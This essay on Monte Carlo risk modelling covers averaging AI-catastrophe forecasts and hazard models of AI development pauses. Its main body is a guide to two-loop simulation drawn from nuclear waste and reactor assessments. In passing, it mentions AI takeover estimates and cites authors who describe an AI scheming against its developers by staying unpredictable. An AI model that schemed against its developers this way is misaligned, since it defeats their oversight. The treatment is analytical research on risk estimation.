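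Geometric means are appropriate for combining several forecasters' estimates of the same probability, and many people who study forecasting would use them for this. Estimates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, for example, combine to about 1 in 100. Another commenter thought Froolow's data were closer to this case because they were in effect a survey. The critic proposed combining people's opinions about each step geometrically, then putting a distribution around each step, simulating, and taking the arithmetic mean of the results.

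The disagreement therefore depends on whether a synthetic forecast is an opinion or a possible state of the world. Froolow treated it as a possible state of the world by using the distribution to say how likely we are to live in a world with a risk below 1%. On that reading, the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the risk across all the possible worlds.

Multiplying steps together widens the gap between the two averages. If half the answers to each of six questions were 20% and half were 98%, the arithmetic mean of the synthetic forecasts would be 4.2% and the geometric mean of the odds 0.8%. A single low answer lowers the whole forecast, and with six questions most forecasts contain at least one.

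Some critics object to that structure because a catastrophe might happen by a route that skips one of the steps. Under the made-up answers above, 66% of forecasts give a risk below 1%. Adding a second route with its own separately drawn steps reduces that share to at most 43%, but only if the two routes depend on different unknowns. If both depend on how hard alignment is, forecasts that are low for one route will tend to be low for the other, so adding the second route reduces the share by less.

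Froolow replied that there were sound reasons for using the geometric mean, though not ones worth arguing hard for, and that the main point was that either average only summarizes the distribution. An average can be a poor guide to action. The critic agreed about distributions but added a condition that applies to any model with simulated worlds. Suppose there is a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn. That could be an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or it could be a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. In the second case, the outcome is nearly settled in each world, so an intervention does little unless it can change which world we get. If it can, it does more good in the second case than in the first. An analyst estimating a policy's value should therefore split the worlds by things the policy can't change.

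In 2023 another group rebuilt Carlsmith's model in Analytica, modelling software in which the user draws a chart of linked variables. The software samples each variable once per run and passes the same value to everything that depends on it. If a modeller entered scalable alignment as one variable linked to three paths, all three would automatically share the same draw.

### A known hazard and an unknown productivity

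Models that follow AI development month by month usually use a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe if one hasn't happened already. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.39.

Li Gan, an economist, uses this method to study proposals for slowing AI down. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on the monthly hazard and a limit on how long development is delayed. The model covers the period from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Its hazard has this form:

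```
hazard = (danger of running the current AI + danger of advancing to the next)
         × e^(−safety knowledge)
```

Safety research adds to safety knowledge at a rate that depends on how productive the research is. That productivity is a fixed unknown, and the regulator has to choose a rule before learning its value. Gan treats the two kinds of danger as known functions of the AI's capability. The functions come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%.

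Gan puts no distribution on that value and runs no Monte Carlo simulation, so nothing can be redrawn. Each promise must instead hold at every productivity above some lower bound. In the example, no rule can satisfy both promises if productivity might be below 0.57 of its assumed value. One plan satisfies both at 0.69 or above. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the original development path a year late and puts all its spare computing power into more safety research. Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8% at a productivity of 0.69 and 2% at 1.

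A worst-case bound doesn't give the regulator the probability that the promise will hold. Estimating that requires a distribution on productivity, and the answer then depends heavily on whether the program draws productivity once per run or every month. Suppose productivity is either 0.5 or 1.5, at even odds, and stays fixed throughout the plan. If it is 0.5, the plan ends with a hazard of about 0.18 a month, nearly four times the limit of 0.049, so the chance of breaking the promise is 50%. If the program instead drew productivity again each month, good months would offset bad ones over the 30 months of the plan, and the promise would be broken in about one run in 6,000.

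The size of the hazard is also unknown. Gan notes that forecasters have put the chance of an AI takeover this century at 25% and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for related outcomes. Gan also reruns the example at lower values, one at a time. The bounds on productivity stay the same because the monthly limit falls with the hazard. A limit already written into law would not fall this way. If the limit stays at 0.049 a month and the hazards are 13 times lower throughout, as a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply, the lowest workable productivity falls from 0.57 to about 0.21.

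If 75% and 10% are equally likely, the average chance of catastrophe at full speed is 42.5%. Redrawing the hazard every month would give about 50%, which is too high for the same reason as in the 25-year example earlier. Unlike in that example, an analyst here learns little from surviving the early part of AI development, because three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. Fifteen quiet months would lower the credence in the dangerous case from 50% to only 42%, compared with about 25% if the hazard were constant.

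### Two countries facing the same unknown

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a second country. It models a leader and a follower that could agree to pause and monitor each other. Both countries have the same hazard functions, and the model adds their hazards together. When both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 28% if the figure for full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%.

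Adding the hazards is correct within each of these cases, since the model treats the functions as known. But if nobody knows which case is real, a program should draw the size of the hazard once and use it for both countries, because their AI systems may differ but are likely to be about equally hard to control.

The unknown hazard affects when an agreement can hold, as well as the total. In this model, an agreement holds only if each country would restart development after catching the other cheating. At the high hazard, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting, and the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause. Given the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. At the low hazard, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they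 would stop paying for monitoring after month 0.1. No date therefore works at both hazards. An analyst who ran the model once with a middling hazard would get a third answer and might never notice this.

Gan assumes that inspectors detect a cheating country at a constant, known rate per month. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. At a rate of 0.032 a month, inspectors would have a 32% chance of detecting the cheating in that time, which is just enough to deter it in the main example.

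Now suppose there are even odds that the inspection methods catch cheats at twice the assumed rate or never catch any, and nobody knows which. The average rate is the same, but the chance of catching a cheat within 12 months falls to 27%, which is no longer enough to deter cheating. Raising it back to 32% takes about a third more monitoring. This shortens the agreement, because the follower could catch up faster as computing power grows during the pause. With a known rate, the most monitoring that the countries will pay for can deter cheating as long as catching up takes at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9. With the unknown rate, catching up has to take at least 9.1 months, which is true only until about month 10.

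Redrawing the quality of the inspections each month would hide most of this risk. The model would make a whole year of useless inspections very unlikely, when a cheating country actually has an even chance of getting one.

### Constant rates for imagined catastrophes

Insurers often describe rare losses with a compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss drawn independently from the same distribution. The expected loss per year is the annual rate times the average loss per event. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this process for AI catastrophes, including ones that have never happened.

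In their procedure, one group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, such as a terrorist who gets an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each kind of event would occur and how much it would cost. Keeping the groups apart is meant to let the underwriters be sceptical of a frightening story. An agency adds up the results, publishes them, and commissions the next story. The procedure follows US terrorism insurance, where the government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack.

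For events that have happened, Carpenter and colleagues estimate the rate by dividing the number of events by the number of years observed. The variance of that estimate is the rate divided by the number of years. For an event that has never happened, the estimated rate and its variance are both zero, which implies certainty that it never will. Yet an event with a true rate of 0.6 a year has a 5% chance of not happening in five years. The scheme therefore relies on the underwriters' judgement for estimates of imagined events.

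The rate in this model is constant, so it is a fixed quantity and is never redrawn. But once the underwriters supply an estimate, the process runs as if that estimate were the true rate. Suppose they think a certain kind of catastrophe happens either once or 19 times a century, at even odds. The average rate is 0.1 a year, or one event per decade.

| Over ten years | Rate known to be 0.1 a year | Rate either 0.01 or 0.19 a year |
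|---|---|---|
| Average number of events | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no events | 37% | 53% |
| Chance of three or more | 8% | 15% |

An insurer could go the whole decade without a disaster more often than the simple model predicts, and could also face a series of disasters nearly twice as often as it predicts.

Because the rate is unknown, the first event also gives evidence about how likely later ones are. In a Poisson process with a known rate, an event today doesn't change the probability of one tomorrow. Carpenter and colleagues think this lack of memory may suit an AI that schemes against its developers, because such a system would avoid making itself predictable. Even if they are right, an analyst who doesn't know the rate should update on what happens. If the first event came almost at once, the analyst's credence in the higher rate would rise from 50% to 95%, and the expected rate from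 0.1 to 0.18 a year. Ten years without an event would instead lower the expected rate to about 0.036 a year.

The model also allows for errors in the underwriters' cost estimates, but it redraws this fixed unknown for every event by adding a separate random error, with an average of zero, to each loss. An underwriter who has misjudged the cost of decontaminating a subway system will have misjudged it for every attack of that type, so the model should draw the error once for each kind of catastrophe. With 20 events of the same kind and a typical error of $500 million each, separate errors contribute about $2.2 billion to the standard deviation of the total loss, while a single shared error would contribute $10 billion.

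The same applies across kinds of catastrophe. The model adds them up as independent processes, which is reasonable for a car bomb and a flood. But a nerve agent attack and an attack on the power grid might both depend on whether AI models will help people who ask for help with such attacks. If they will, both rates are higher than the underwriters thought, and the agency's total includes both underestimates.

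## Running a two-loop simulation

A program can avoid redrawing fixed unknowns by drawing each one once per run, before the loop over attacks or years. But it then produces a single list of losses, which doesn't show whether a very bad year came from bad luck or from an AI model that was more dangerous than expected. A two-loop simulation, also called nested or second-order Monte Carlo, separates these explanations by simulating many years in each simulated world. Its *outer loop* draws the fixed unknowns that define each world, and its *inner loop* draws the chance events within that world.

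### Reactors and buried waste

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990) estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. For each plant, the analysts drew between 150 and 250 sets of values for the uncertain inputs, many of which came from panels of experts. They then ran a complete risk analysis with each set, so if five sets gave a risk ten times higher than the rest, they could look at those five to find out why.

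Jon Helton, a mathematician who worked on assessments of nuclear waste sites for Sandia National Laboratories, gives the clearest accounts of the method. *Computational Structure of a Performance Assessment Involving Stochastic and Subjective Uncertainty* (Helton, 1996) describes the assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a New Mexico repository, about 2,000 feet underground in salt, for waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited how much radioactive material could escape over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding the limit had to be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit below 1 in 1,000.

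The main danger was that people in the distant future would drill into the site while looking for oil or other resources. Each pass of the inner loop drew one possible 10,000-year history, including when and where people drilled, whether they hit waste, whether they also hit pressurised brine, and how they plugged the hole. At the assumed drilling rate, an average history had about 27 holes, of which five or six hit waste. The outer loop drew values for 57 physical quantities that stay the same however many holes people drill, such as how easily fluid flows through an old borehole and how strongly the waste resists being torn apart by a drill.

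A single simulated world gives one exceedance curve for the amount released, and an analyst can compare that curve with the EPA's two limits. But nobody knew the values of the 57 quantities, so the EPA also required the full range of curves from different worlds and 95% statistical confidence that the average of the curves met the limits. It accepted that nobody could prove how a site would behave over 10,000 years and asked for a "reasonable expectation" instead.

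The rules for Yucca Mountain, a proposed site in Nevada for high-level radioactive waste, also used both kinds of information. They limited the yearly radiation dose to a person living nearby. Helton and Sallaberry (2012), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, explain that the NRC applied this limit to the mean dose, averaged over both chance and the fixed unknowns. The spread between worlds helped show whether there was a reasonable expectation of meeting the limit.

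The Yucca Mountain assessment had 392 fixed unknowns, including how often volcanic activity would reach the site. The outer loop drew this rate, and the inner loop used it to draw the eruptions. The analysts calculated doses separately for volcanoes, earthquakes and containers that failed early, then added them up. Helton and Sallaberry call it essential to use the same 300 worlds for every type of event. If each type had its own worlds, the program would redraw any unknown that affected more than one type.

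### The algorithm

For the misuse model, the procedure is:

1. Draw one value for every fixed unknown. Together these values make up a simulated world.
2. Keep those values and simulate many years, drawing the chance events afresh in each year.
3. From those years, calculate the world's average loss and its exceedance curve, and save both.
4. Go back to step 1 and repeat until there are enough worlds.
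5. At each size of loss, calculate the mean and the percentiles of the saved curves.

The example with 100 attacks a year and a success chance between roughly 0.3% and 14.6% shows what the output looks like. The analyst's belief about the success chance follows the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, and the program counts losses in successful attacks:

```
repeat 1,000 times:                          # outer loop: one world
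    success_chance = draw_beta(1, 19)
    results = empty list
    repeat 10,000 times:                     # inner loop: one year
        successes = 0
        repeat 100 times:                    # one attack
            if random() < success_chance:
                successes = successes + 1
        add successes to results
    save mean(results) and exceedance_curve(results)

for each number of successes from 1 to 100:
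    calculate the mean, 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles
    of the 1,000 saved curves at that number
```

The loop over attacks is part of simulating a year, so this is still a two-loop simulation. A model with several fixed unknowns would draw them all when it draws the success chance. Analysts can also use existing software to nest one sampling loop inside another. Osman, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors*, describe how DAKOTA, a toolkit for running other programs with varied inputs, can do this.

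### Three programs compared

An analyst could simulate a million years of this example in three ways. A program with the redrawing error picks a new success chance for every attack. A one-loop program picks a new one each year and uses it for all 100 of that year's attacks. A two-loop program picks 1,000 success chances and simulates 1,000 years with each.

| Output from a million simulated years | New value per attack (wrong) | New value per year (one loop) | 1,000 worlds of 1,000 years (two loops) |
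|---|---|---|---|
| Mean successes in a year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of successes in a year | 2.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Chance of 20 or more successes in a year | 1 in 10 million | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 90% range for the *expected* annual successes | Not shown | Not shown | 0.3 to 14.6 |
| Typical sampling error in the mean | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.15 |

The one-loop program gives the correct overall distribution of losses in a year, which is enough for an analyst who only wants the chance that next year's loss exceeds some amount. The second loop is needed only to show how much of the spread comes from luck and how much from the fixed unknowns. In this example, luck within a world contributes 4.5 to the variance and differences between worlds contribute 22.6.

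The one-loop program also estimates the overall mean far more precisely, because its million years come from a million different worlds, while the two-loop program has only 1,000 worlds. The worlds' means have a standard deviation of 4.8, so the average of 1,000 of them has a typical error of 4.8 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.15. To reduce that error much, the analyst has to simulate more worlds rather than more years in the same worlds. For a fixed total number of simulated years, simulating one year per world gives the most precise estimate of the mean, and this is the same as running the one-loop program.

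### Reading the curves

The two-loop program produces 1,000 exceedance curves. Plotted with loss size on the horizontal axis, every curve falls from left to right. Each curve shows how much losses vary by chance from year to year in one possible world, and the distance between curves shows how much the risk depends on which world is the real one.

The graph can be read by drawing a vertical line through the curves at one size of loss. The line crosses each curve at a probability. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008) explain in *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* that luck determines each of these probabilities, and that there are many of them because the fixed unknowns are uncertain. The program calculates the mean and percentiles of the probabilities on the line. Connecting these values across all sizes of loss gives the mean curve and the percentile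 curves.

| Successes in a year | 5th percentile curve | Median curve | Mean curve | 95th percentile curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 24% | 97% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| At least 5 | 0.001% | 29% | 41% | 99.9% |
| At least 10 | Nearly 0 | 0.3% | 16% | 93% |
| At least 20 | Nearly 0 | Less than 1 in a billion | 2.2% | 8.6% |

These are exact values, which a simulation would approximate. The mean curve is the same as the exceedance curve from the one-loop program. It gives a 2.2% chance of 20 or more successes next year, taking all the uncertainty into account. On the median curve, the chance is below one in a billion. Both are correct, because 20 successes will practically never happen in a typical world, and about nine-tenths of the 2.2% comes from the most dangerous 5% of worlds.

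Suppose a regulator, following the EPA's approach, allows at most a 10% chance of 10 or more successes in a year. About 71% of the worlds meet this limit, but the chance on the mean curve is 16%, which exceeds it.

The mean curve may not resemble the curve for any possible world. In the earlier yes-or-no example, there is a 10% credence that the AI model is capable, and if it is, each attack has a 50% chance of success. That simulation has only two distinct curves. One is zero everywhere, and the other stays close to 100% up to about 35 successes before it drops. The mean curve is close to 10% from 1 success to about 35, although neither of the two curves is near 10% in that range.

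With a single fixed unknown, as in the table, the 95th percentile curve is the curve for one world, in which the success chance is 14.6%. With several unknowns, the world at the 95th percentile for small losses can differ from the one at the 95th percentile for large losses, so the percentile curve may join points from many worlds.

### How many years to simulate in each world

A simulation with too few years in each world gives noisy results, and the noise looks just like uncertainty about the fixed unknowns. If two worlds have the same true average loss but the program simulates only ten years in each, their estimated averages will differ by luck. Anyone looking at the output would think that the worlds themselves differed. With K simulated years per world:

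```
Var(estimated means) = Var(true means) + (average variance within a world) / K
```

In the example, the variance of the estimated means is 22.6 + 4.5/K, where K is the number of years simulated per world. With 10 years per world, the standard deviation is 4.80 instead of the true 4.76, so 10 years would be enough for an analyst who only wanted the range of expected annual losses.

Rare events need far more inner-loop runs. Suppose every world has the same 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in a year, so there is no uncertainty about the probability. The program estimates this probability in each world by counting catastrophes in K runs, and the standard error of each estimate is √(0.001 × 0.999 / K).

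| Years simulated per world | Standard error | Worlds with no catastrophe | 5th to 95th percentile of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | 90% | 0 to 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 37% | 0 to 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | Almost none | 0.05% to 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | None | 0.08% to 0.12% |

With 100 years per world, the median estimate is zero and the 95th percentile is 1%, ten times the true annual probability. An analyst could easily report that the catastrophe is probably impossible but might have a 1% chance each year, even though the whole range comes from simulating too few years. The mean of the estimates is still about 0.1%, so checking it won't reveal the problem.

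As a rule of thumb, the number of years should be at least 100 divided by the smallest probability of interest, so that each world has about 100 events. This gives a standard error of about a tenth of the probability. The analyst can also measure the noise directly by setting every fixed unknown to a single value and running both loops as usual. All the worlds are then identical, so any difference between their curves is noise.

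A Japanese study of reactor accidents shows how hard this can be to judge from published results. In *Uncertainty Analysis of Dynamic PRA Using Nested Monte Carlo Simulations*, Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues (2022) estimated the chance that a plant without power would release a large amount of radioactive material within hours. Their central estimate, from 6,723 inner simulations, was 0.14%. Repeating the estimate for 200 sets of fixed unknowns gave estimates from 0.09% to 0.36%.

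They must have weighted the 6,723 runs, because their results include sequences of events with probabilities as low as 3 in 100 million, far too low to get by counting equally weighted runs. Counting releases that way would have given each estimate a standard error of 0.045 percentage points, about a third of the central figure, and much of the range could then have been noise. Weighting may have made the noise much smaller.

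### How many worlds to draw

The number of worlds limits how precisely the program can estimate percentiles. With 100 randomly drawn worlds, the program can rank the results from lowest to highest and take the 95th as the 95th percentile, but that result depends heavily on which few dangerous worlds are drawn. Nine times out of ten, its true percentile will be between the 90th and the 97th. With 1,000 worlds, the same range for the 950th result is about the 94th to the 96th.

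The EPA set its own minimum number of curves for the New Mexico site. There had to be enough that, at each of the EPA's two limits, the highest curve had at least a 95% probability of being above the 99th percentile of all possible curves. One random curve has a 99% chance of falling below that percentile, so n curves all fall below it with probability 0.99ⁿ. Helton gives 298 as the smallest number that meets the requirement, but the exact answer is 299, because 298 curves give a probability just under 95%.

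The assessment used 300 worlds, in three separate batches of 100. It drew each batch with *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads the draws more evenly than ordinary random sampling. For 100 worlds, the method divides each unknown's distribution into 100 equally likely slices, draws one value from each slice, and pairs the values of different unknowns at random. In the misuse example, 100 ordinary draws would usually include between one and nine worlds from the most dangerous 5%, while a Latin hypercube sample would always include exactly five.

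This guarantee covers each unknown separately. If a catastrophe needs three unknowns to take extreme values together, a Latin hypercube sample can miss that combination as easily as a random sample. An analyst who thinks some unknowns are linked also has to build in the link. Helton's team paired the values using a method that produced the correlations they wanted and kept accidental ones close to zero.

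The draws in a Latin hypercube sample depend on each other, so the usual formula for the standard error doesn't apply. Instead, each of the three batches gives its own mean curve, and the differences between these curves show how precise their average is. With only three batches, a 95% confidence interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, compared with about 2 for a large number of batches.

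### Replacing the inner loop with a formula

The program above simulates a billion attacks, which is manageable because the arithmetic is simple. Helton and colleagues simulated about 100 billion sets of wave conditions for a sea dike, using one short equation to determine whether the dike would break. They drew 10 million sets in each of 10,256 worlds. They drew 10,000 of the worlds at random and used the other 256 to cover every combination of the highest and lowest values of eight unknowns, because random sampling would almost never have produced those combinations.

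For the misuse example, the inner loop isn't even necessary. Once the success chance is fixed, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and a standard formula gives the whole exceedance curve. The program then needs only one calculation per world, and it has no inner noise:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    success_chance = draw_beta(1, 19)
    save binomial_exceedance_curve(100, success_chance)
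```

If damage also varies between attacks, a program can still save time by drawing the number of successes each year from the binomial distribution, then drawing a damage figure for each success. This replaces 100 draws per year with one for the number of successes and an average of five for the damage.

NUREG-1150 also calculated the results within each world instead of simulating them. For each set of inputs, the analysts multiplied the frequencies of events that could start an accident by tables of probabilities for moving from one stage of the accident to the next, and then by the average harm from each type of release. SaferAI's cyber models similarly have only an outer loop, and use a formula for the expected annual loss in place of an inner loop.

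For Yucca Mountain, analysts calculated the expected dose in each world over the first 20,000 years by numerical integration, which gave smooth curves over time. For the million-year period, they had to estimate the dose from earthquakes by random sampling, and the curves for individual worlds were rougher.

### Running an expensive model less often

Some models take hours to run once. In the New Mexico assessment, the program that simulated the flow of brine and gas took one or two hours per run on a computer of the time. Running it separately for 10,000 histories in each of 300 worlds would have taken at least 340 years. Helton's team instead ran it 1,800 times, an average of six times per world. They calculated the effects of one or two drill holes made at certain fixed times, then combined and interpolated those results to estimate releases for histories with many holes.

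The Yucca Mountain analysts treated earthquakes in a similar way. In each world, they ran the full model for six earthquake times and five amounts of damage to the waste containers. Those 30 runs let them estimate the dose for thousands of random sequences of earthquakes.

A *surrogate model* extends this idea. It is a fast approximation, often a machine-learning model, trained on a limited number of full runs to predict the results of others. Zheng and colleagues used one whenever earlier runs made the result predictable and ran the full accident model for the rest. Without some shortcut, the number of full runs is the inner sample size times the outer one, or about 1.3 million if all 200 of their estimates used 6,723 runs. But if a surrogate underestimates the damage from a certain type of accident, it will do so every time that type comes up. Its error is therefore another fixed unknown,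 and more simulation won't average it out.

It is also possible to do a single set of runs and reweight them for each world. Meynaoui, Marrel and Laurent (2022), in *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators*, used reweighting to find out how the importance of different inputs changed with the distributions they assumed for those inputs. Their application was a severe accident in a sodium-cooled reactor, where a full double loop would have needed too many runs. The method relies on this identity:

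```
average of g(z) when z follows f  =  average of g(z) × f(z)/h(z) when z follows h
```

Here h is the distribution the program sampled from, f is the distribution in the world of interest, and g is any result that depends on the draw z. Each run gets a weight equal to the likelihood of its draw under f divided by its likelihood under h.

In the misuse example, suppose the program simulates 10,000 years with a success chance of 5%. A year with k successes gets this weight in a world with success chance p:

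```
weight = (p / 0.05)^k × ((1 − p) / 0.95)^(100 − k)
```

This works well only if the two distributions are similar. For a success chance of 6%, the 10,000 weighted years are as informative as about 8,100 ordinary ones, and for 8%, about 1,500. For 15%, they are less informative than one ordinary year, because hardly any of the simulated years had enough successes to be typical of that world. The analyst would have to sample from a wider distribution to begin with, or use several sets of runs.

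Reweighting also works only for unknowns that change how likely the chance events are. The drilling rate is an example, because a given pattern of holes releases the same amount of material whatever the rate was. If an unknown changes the consequences of those events, as the strength of the waste does, the program has to run the model again.

### Dividing the loops by computing cost

Even with these shortcuts, two full loops of random draws can be too slow for detailed simulations of reactor accidents. In *Deterministic sampling for propagating epistemic and aleatory uncertainty*, Rahman, Karanki and colleagues (2018) judged ordinary two-loop sampling impractical for many of these simulations. They tried replacing the random draws with a small number of input values chosen to reproduce the main features of each distribution. They found this efficient on a simulated loss of power at a nuclear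 plant.

In July 2026, engineers from the Belgian company Tractebel and the Université libre de Bruxelles presented a two-loop method that assigns inputs to loops by how they affect the course of an accident, rather than by whether their uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026, *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*). The aim is to reduce the number of simulations. Their example is a small break in a reactor's cooling pipes. The inner loop varies the pressure at which emergency water injection starts and the delay before the main coolant pumps stop, both of which can change what happens next. The outer loop contains all the other inputs, including the size of the break and a coefficient for how fast water escapes through it.

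The simulation of the most worrying case, in which only the low-pressure injection pumps work, used six sets of outer values and 12 combinations of inner ones, for 72 runs in total. In 12 of them, the fuel got hotter than the 600 °C limit. With the runs weighted by their probabilities, the chance of staying within the limit was 83%. Across all the pump configurations, it was 99.98%, because this case is so unlikely.

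If the weights are right, these overall probabilities are valid whichever loop an input belongs to. But the difference between the outer sets doesn't represent uncertainty about fixed unknowns, because the outer loop contains both kinds of input. The size of the break would vary from one accident to another, but the coefficient describes how water flows through a break, so an error in it would affect every accident.

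The 17% chance of overheating could therefore mean that about one such accident in six would overheat the fuel, or that there is a one in six chance that nearly all of them would. The published figures suggest the former, because one outer set accounts for exactly 12 runs. A separate analysis by Yu and colleagues found that the smallest breaks gave the hottest fuel, so the set with the smallest break probably produced all the failures. An analyst who divides the loops by computing time has to do extra work like this to learn what the usual division would have shown directly.

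### Mistakes and how they show

Plotting about 50 of the individual curves alongside the mean and percentile curves will reveal most programming mistakes. The table uses the misuse example, with other inputs added where needed.

| Mistake | What happens to the curves |
|---|---|
| The inner loop draws a new success chance for each year | All the worlds have nearly the same curve. The mean curve is correct, but the range between worlds disappears. |
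| The inner loop draws a new success chance for each attack | All the worlds have nearly the same curve, and it falls too steeply. The chance of 20 or more successes is close to zero instead of 2.2%. |
| The outer loop draws the year's number of attacks, although it varies by chance | Each curve is too steep and the curves are too far apart, but the mean curve is still correct. |
| Each world has too few years | The curves fall in visible steps, and many reach zero early. The percentile curves move closer together as the analyst adds years. |
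| There are too few worlds | Individual curves look smooth, but the 95th percentile curve changes noticeably when the analyst runs the program again. |
| Two parts of the model use different worlds, although they share an unknown | The curves for each part are correct, but the curves for the total loss are too close together. |
| The program resets its random number generator before drawing each world | Every curve is exactly the same. |
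| The program resets the generator after drawing each world's fixed unknowns | The curves have similar bumps because every world has the same luck. Adding worlds doesn't smooth the bumps out of the mean curve. |

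## Deciding when to separate the uncertainties and how to report them

A two-loop simulation takes more work to write, run and explain than a single loop, and some decisions don't need one. Even a single loop must still draw each fixed unknown at the right level.

### When expected loss is enough

Suppose a company faces the risk in the small misuse model, where the expected annual loss is either $2 million or $18 million, at even odds. A defence that costs $4 million a year would halve the damage, preventing an average of $5 million in losses a year, so a company that cares only about its average costs should buy it. The company would make the same choice if it knew that the expected annual loss was exactly $10 million. The US National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) warns that basing decisions on the tail of a distribution instead of its mean will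 typically misallocate scarce resources.

The mean still has to be right, and redrawing a fixed unknown can change it. In the earlier two-step attack, redrawing cut the expected number of successes from two to one. If each success costs $1 million, redrawing would lower the estimated loss from $2 million to $1 million, and a $1.5 million defence that stops every attack would wrongly seem too expensive.

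Many decision makers also care about more than the average. Paté-Cornell points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that a rational decision requires the decision maker's attitude to risk as well as an estimate of the risk. A company that could survive losing $10 million every year but not $18 million needs to know whether the larger annual loss is possible.

### Limits on large losses

In the example with 100 attacks a year and a success chance between roughly 0.3% and 14.6%, a regulator might require the chance of 10 or more successes in a year to be below 20%. The overall chance is 16%, so the AI model passes, and a single loop is enough to show this. A stricter regulator might require 95% confidence that the chance is below 20%. Only about 76% of the simulated worlds meet that limit, so the AI model fails, and the analyst needs two loops to show this. A program that redraws the success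 chance for every attack gives 2.8% in every world and would pass the AI model under both rules.

Even a regulator who uses the overall chance may want to know how much it could change. EPRI tells nuclear analysts to use mean values confidently in decisions, but also to ask how close those values are to a threshold.

Fixed unknowns affect an insurer's total exposure differently. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million to each client that suffers a successful attack, with at most one claim per client per year. Every client has the same chance of a claim, either 0.2% or 1.8% at even odds, depending on what one AI model can do. The insurer wants a 99% chance that it can pay all of next year's claims.

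| Clients | Reserve per client, redrawn for each client | Reserve per client, drawn once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $18,000 | $27,000 |
| 10,000 | $12,400 | $20,800 |

As the insurer adds clients, the redrawn figure falls towards $10,000 and the correct one towards $18,000. A single loop gives the correct reserve. Separating the uncertainties also explains why that reserve can't fall below $18,000, since adding clients averages out the luck but they all face the same AI model.

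### What an evaluation could still teach

The company with an expected annual loss of either $2 million or $18 million could buy another defence, which costs $9 million a year and prevents 80% of the damage. The defence would save $8 million on average, so the company shouldn't buy it without further information. But if the company knew its expected loss was $18 million, the defence would save $14.4 million, a gain of $5.4 million after its cost. A perfect evaluation of the AI model has a 50% chance of revealing this, so it is worth $2.7 million for one year's decision.

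If the company instead knew that the expected annual loss was $10 million, an evaluation would be worth nothing because it couldn't change the company's choice. The mean is $10 million in both cases, so an analyst who reports only the mean can't tell the company whether to pay for the evaluation.

Real evaluations make mistakes, which lowers their value. If a test flags a capable AI model 80% of the time and wrongly flags an incapable one 10% of the time, its value falls to about $1.8 million. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, shows that knowing in advance whether the event will happen is worth at least as much as knowing its true probability, so the value of foreseeing the event is an upper limit on the value of any evaluation of the probability.

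People can also learn by acting. *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability*, an essay about gambling machines, compares two gambles that have the same average payout chance of 45% but different best strategies. Suppose each play costs $1 and a win pays $2. If the chance is always 45%, each play loses 10 cents on average, so nobody should start. If the machine is equally likely to be one that pays out 90% of the time or one that never does, a gambler who is allowed ten plays should try it once and continue only after a win. This strategy gains $3.14 on average.

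More testing doesn't resolve every fixed unknown. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that a machine-learning system can have epistemic uncertainty that no amount of training data reduces. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more samples would reduce from uncertainty that only a different kind of information would. Similarly, an analyst would learn little about how an AI model fares against active defenders from a thousand more runs on AISI's undefended test networks. When estimating the value of an evaluation, analysts should count only the unknowns it can resolve.

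### Do the bounds only reflect the sorting?

All of this assumes that the range between worlds means something. Jyrkama and Pandey (2015), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, argue that it often doesn't. Their example is a pipe that cracks and eventually leaks:

```
time to leak = time until the crack starts + wall thickness / growth rate
```

The wall is 40 mm thick. The time until a crack starts follows a Weibull distribution, a common choice for failure times, with a shape parameter of 3 and a scale parameter of 480 months. The crack's growth rate follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5 mm a month and a standard deviation of 1 mm a month. The pipe leaks after 437 months on average, with a 95% chance of leaking between months 150 and 750.

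Jyrkama and Pandey hold that if these distributions are correct, the chance of a leak by a given month is a fixed number, such as 96% by month 720. It is uncertain only because the number of simulation runs is limited, and a larger simulation would remove that uncertainty.

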